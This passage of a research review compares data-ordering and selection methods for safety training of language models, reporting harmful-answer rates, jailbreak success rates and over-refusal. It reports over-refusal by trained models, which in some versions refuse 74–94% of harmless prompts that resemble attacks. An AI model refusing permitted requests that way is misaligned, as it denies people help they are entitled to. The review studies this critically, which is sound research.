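The training method, Staged-Competence, sorts about 7,400 pairs by this score and splits them into three equal buckets. The model trains on the easiest bucket for five epochs, then on the middle one, then on the hardest. After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

Each bucket also has its own easy-to-hard schedule. Let $d$ be a pair's rank within the bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. At step $t$ of $T$, the model trains only on pairs with $d \le c(t)$, where

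$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

and $c_0$ is 0.01. Half of the bucket is available after a quarter of the stage, and all of it only at the end.

This schedule reduces the influence of the hardest pairs as well as delaying them. A pair with rank $d$ becomes available after roughly a fraction $d^2$ of the stage, and its chance of selection then falls as the pool grows. If each batch is a random draw from the pool, the expected number of times the model trains on the pair in five epochs is

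$$5\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 10(1-d)$$

The easiest pairs get about ten uses each, middling pairs get five, and pairs in the hardest tenth get less than one on average. Roughly a tenth of the pairs in each bucket are never used. An "easy-first" curriculum like this is therefore also a mild form of dropping hard examples.

Updating the reference model has a separate effect, because it resets the weight DPO gives each pair. Once a pair's margin reaches 3, its weight is only 0.05. After the update, every margin is 0 again and every weight is 0.5, so the model gets strong updates even on pairs that resemble the ones it has already learned. The penalty now keeps the model close to the previous stage's model instead of the original, so it can move much further from where it began. The gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe answers ended up about three times as large as with ordinary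 DPO. A larger gap alone doesn't make a model safer, as the failed DPO runs in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* showed.

### How much safer the models became

The share of harmful answers was 9.9% after Staged-Competence, compared with 23.5% after ordinary DPO, averaged over three training seeds, three models and three benchmarks. The benchmark prompts were so unlike the training prompts that a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

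The models also resisted attacks better. The average success rate of five methods for getting round refusals fell from 33.6% to 22.7% for Llama, from 48.0% to 31.2% for Qwen and from 30.8% to 8.8% for Yi. MMLU scores fell by between 0.9 and 3.0 points, and over-refusal on *XSTest* stayed below 2%.

The improvement extended to kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. In an earlier set of single runs, Kumar and colleagues sorted the benchmark prompts by type. For types that each made up less than 5% of the training data, such as fraud and malware, the harmful share fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. For the better-covered types, it fell by about the same proportion, from 16.5% to 4.4%.

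How much a developer would gain depends on the starting model and the data. On a larger, noisier set of 45,175 pairs, the share of harmful responses fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama. The ordinary releases of the three models already refuse most harmful requests, so they had little room to improve. The largest change among them was on SORRY-Bench, where Llama's share fell from 6.7% to 3.8%.

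### Is it the difficulty score or the schedule?

The earlier single runs also compared Staged-Competence with three simpler curricula. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the percentages of harmful answers were:

| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference updates | Llama | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | random | no | 23.6 | 32.9 | 8.8 |
| Sequential | fixed, easy to hard | no | 12.2 | 25.7 | 3.3 |
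| Sqrt-Competence | growing pool | no | 14.6 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| Curri-DPO | three buckets, random within each | yes | 17.1 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Staged-Competence | three buckets, growing pool in each | yes | 11.4 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The Sequential row is the best evidence that the score matters, because that method differs from ordinary DPO only in the order of the pairs. Sequential reduced harmful answers on all three models, and on Llama it achieved nearly all the benefit of the full method. It also lowered the success rate of two attacks on Llama and Yi, but not on Qwen.

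Qwen's results are harder to explain. The growing pool alone produced no gain and the buckets with reference updates produced a gain of 10 points, but the two together produced a gain of 29. The parts may reinforce each other, or the single run may have been lucky. Across all three models, the advantage of Staged-Competence was 16 points in the single runs and 13.6 in later runs, which used three seeds and slightly less training data.

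All four curricula use the same difficulty score, and none of the experiments replaces it with a random one. Sorting by $q$ could also sort the pairs by something else, such as the length of the refusal or the dataset they came from, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of difficulty. The Sequential curriculum also repeats one fixed order in every epoch, while ordinary DPO shuffles the pairs.

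A simple control would be to shuffle the scores among the pairs and rerun Staged-Competence with everything else unchanged. If the resulting model were just as safe, the safety gain would come from the reference updates and the growing pool. Training on the buckets from hardest to easiest would show whether the direction matters. Without these controls, the experiments are stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for its measure of difficulty.

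The result on data efficiency has a similar limitation. With 75% of the pairs, Staged-Competence gave harmful answers to 10.3% of the benchmark prompts for Llama and 16.1% for Qwen, about half as many as ordinary DPO with all the pairs. But Kumar and colleagues removed the rest at random from each bucket, so the test doesn't show which pairs a developer could do without. They also didn't run ordinary DPO on the reduced set. With half of the pairs, the rate of harmful answers was 12.3% for Llama but 46.0% for Qwen, which is worse than ordinary DPO with all the pairs.

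### Training on the prompts that most often fail

Gupta and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by its harmful rate, the share of a model's answers that are harmful. They took 5,000 harmful prompts disguised with role-play or hypothetical framing, sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train, and had three AI judges vote on every answer. The model gave no harmful answers to 2,607 of the prompts and only harmful answers to five. They kept the remaining 2,388 because each had at least one harmful answer and one safe answer for the model to learn from.

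They then fine-tuned the model to imitate one of its own safe answers to each prompt. This was supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, because there were no rejected answers. They trained one version on the half of the prompts with the highest harmful rates and another on a random half. Any prompt that appeared in both halves had the same safe answer.

The hardest half is hard only relative to the rest. It starts at a harmful rate of about 9%, so it includes many prompts that the model refuses nine times out of ten. Much of the easier half was included largely by chance. A prompt with a true harmful rate of 1% has a 47% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 64, so a second round of sampling would admit a rather different set of easy prompts.

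Both versions became much harder to attack, but they also refused most harmless prompts that looked like attacks. An example would be a long role-play about a locksmith that ends by asking how to oil a stiff lock. Across two test sets and two model sizes, the refusal rate on such prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts raised this rate by at most ten percentage points, so the adversarial training data caused most of the increase.

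As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues alternated each harmful prompt with a harmless one in the same style, paired with a helpful answer. This brought the refusal rate down to 30–51% for the 8B model and 52–72% for a 3B one. The results on WildJailbreak, the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, were:

| Training data | 8B: harmful answers | 8B: harmless prompts refused | 3B: harmful answers | 3B: harmless prompts refused |
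|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without the harmless prompts, the choice of half hardly mattered because both halves reduced harmful answers to nearly zero. With harmless prompts mixed in, the hardest half led to 35% fewer harmful answers than the random half for the 8B model and 50% fewer for the 3B model. The refusal rate on harmless prompts was also 14 to 19 points higher with the hardest half.

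To see whether the hard prompts taught the model to recognise harm or only made it stricter, we can borrow a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(1-h) - z(r)$$

Here $h$ is the share of attacks that get harmful answers, $r$ is the share of harmless prompts refused, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. In this simple model, $d'$ rises with the ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts and does not change with strictness alone.

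Training on the hardest prompts shows no sign of making either model better at telling attacks from harmless lookalikes, as measured by $d'$. For the 8B model, $d'$ is 1.96 before training, 1.94 after training on the random half mixed with harmless prompts, and 1.66 after training on the hardest half mixed with harmless prompts. Without the harmless prompts, it is about 1.05 for either half. For the 3B model, $d'$ falls from 1.91 to about 1.4 for either half with harmless prompts and 1.0 without them. These values are rough because the calculation counts every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal.

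The difference between the halves is also uncertain because there was only one training seed. The 3B model fine-tuned only on ordinary harmless prompts gave harmful answers 11.8% of the time at one checkpoint and 15.7% at a later one. That 3.9-point change is larger than the 3.4-point difference between the two mixed versions. Still, the hardest half did better for both models, and also on a second attack benchmark.

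### Choosing varied pairs, or weighting by difficulty

In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) select pairs for variety. They subtract the model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, and pick pairs whose differences are large and together point in many directions. They selected 30,000 pairs (11.6%) from a pool of 259,000 safety pairs.

Their experiments are useful here because they include Selective DPO, the method of dropping high-loss pairs, on safety data. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average share of attacks that failed was:

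| Training data | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.6% |
| Random 30,000 pairs | 81.1% |
| Selective DPO | 91.6% |
| Varied 30,000 pairs | 96.6% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7% |

Dropping the hard pairs made the model more resistant to attacks than selecting pairs at random did. With an 8B model, Selective DPO blocked every attack on three benchmarks, but the model also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. The results table isn't fully reliable, since it gives Selective DPO identical utility scores on two different models.

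Selecting pairs by the size of the difference between the answers, without regard for variety, raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 10.5% to 25.5%. Zhang, Nian and colleagues attribute the increase to this method picking easy pairs that are too similar. A difficulty score also ignores variety, because it rates each pair separately. Fifty versions of the lock request may all have the right difficulty, even though training on all fifty adds little beyond training on one.

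Difficulty can also be measured for a whole category of harm. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category its own safety margin, which tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once it improves. The paper reports better average safety and helpfulness on two models, and smaller gaps between the best and worst categories. An average over a category should be much less noisy than a score for one pair, but it can't identify the hard pairs inside an easy category.

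*HAIR* (Cheng, Ma and Wang, 2025) weights prompts by difficulty in reinforcement learning. A prompt gets more weight when the model's answer is unlike a reference refusal, and a category of prompts gets more when a reward model gives the two very different scores. If similarities run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, the weights for single prompts range only from 0.80 to 1.17. Removing both kinds of weight lowered a safety score from 0.906 to 0.823.

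That result deserves little confidence. In the main comparison, DPO and a second method, both on a Llama model, have exactly the same scores on six of the eight benchmarks as a third method on a Qwen model. Different methods on different models wouldn't produce such a match, so the table must contain errors.

### Why easy-first and hard-first training can both seem to work

The best-supported explanation is that the studies define difficulty differently. Cheng and colleagues call a prompt simple when the model's answer is far from the safe one, because the two are then easy to tell apart. Kumar and colleagues would usually call the same prompt hard, because the model isn't yet answering safely. So a method that favours easy prompts by one study's definition may favour hard ones by the other's.

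The hard examples that Gao and colleagues drop also differ from the ones Gupta and colleagues keep. A pair with a high validation loss has a chosen answer that goes against what the model learned from the rest of the data. A prompt with a high harmful rate has a safe answer that the model wrote itself, so the answer is easy to imitate even though the model often fails to give it. A developer could follow both pieces of advice by keeping requests the model often answers harmfully and discarding pairs whose chosen answer conflicts with the rest of the data.

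Pairs with nearly identical answers pose a different problem. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives examples of unsafe prompts for which a model wrote two refusals before training but complied after DPO. Such pairs have small margins, so a rule that favours small margins could select them, while a rule based on harmful rate would ignore prompts that the model always refuses.

Opposite selection methods also look successful on these tests because a model that refuses more of everything scores better on a benchmark of attacks, and both kinds of selection seem to have made models do so. Models trained with Selective DPO refused 39% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and those trained on the hardest half without harmless prompts refused 84% to 90%. Tests of general helpfulness penalise needless refusals, so a rule that works there may fail on safety data, and vice versa. Staged-Competence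 is the exception so far, with almost no over-refusal on *XSTest*, but that benchmark consists of short, direct questions. Nobody has tested the method on long harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

The starting models may also explain some of the conflict. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused more than half of the 5,000 prompts every time, so it had little left to learn from them. Kumar and colleagues' models began by complying with nearly everything, and difficult pairs might have been too hard for them early in training. Both results would fit the idea of matching the data to the model's current ability, as Lalor and Yu do. To test this, researchers could run the two methods on the same model with and without its built-in refusals.

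Label errors are a plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues removed pairs with unsafe chosen answers, and Gupta and colleagues checked their safe answers with three judges, so their hard examples should contain fewer errors than those in an unfiltered dataset. However, Qi and colleagues saw gains from the pairs with the smallest margins without any such filter, and Gao and colleagues found that correcting labels helped very little. *CompassDPO* (2026) uses the implicit reward margin during training to limit distortion from unreliable comparisons, though a low margin doesn't always mean a bad label. Running the same curriculum on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF before and after filtering would be a more direct test.

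The amount of data matters less than which pairs are kept. In the *DOG-DPO* experiments, increasing a random selection from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs raised Llama-3.2-3B's resistance to attacks only from 81.0% to 81.1%, while a better choice of 30,000 pairs raised it by more than 15 points. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) finds that adding good, varied safety data doesn't consistently make a model safer and tends to weaken its general abilities. Gupta and colleagues compared the hardest half of the data with a random half, so the amount of data can't explain the difference in their results.
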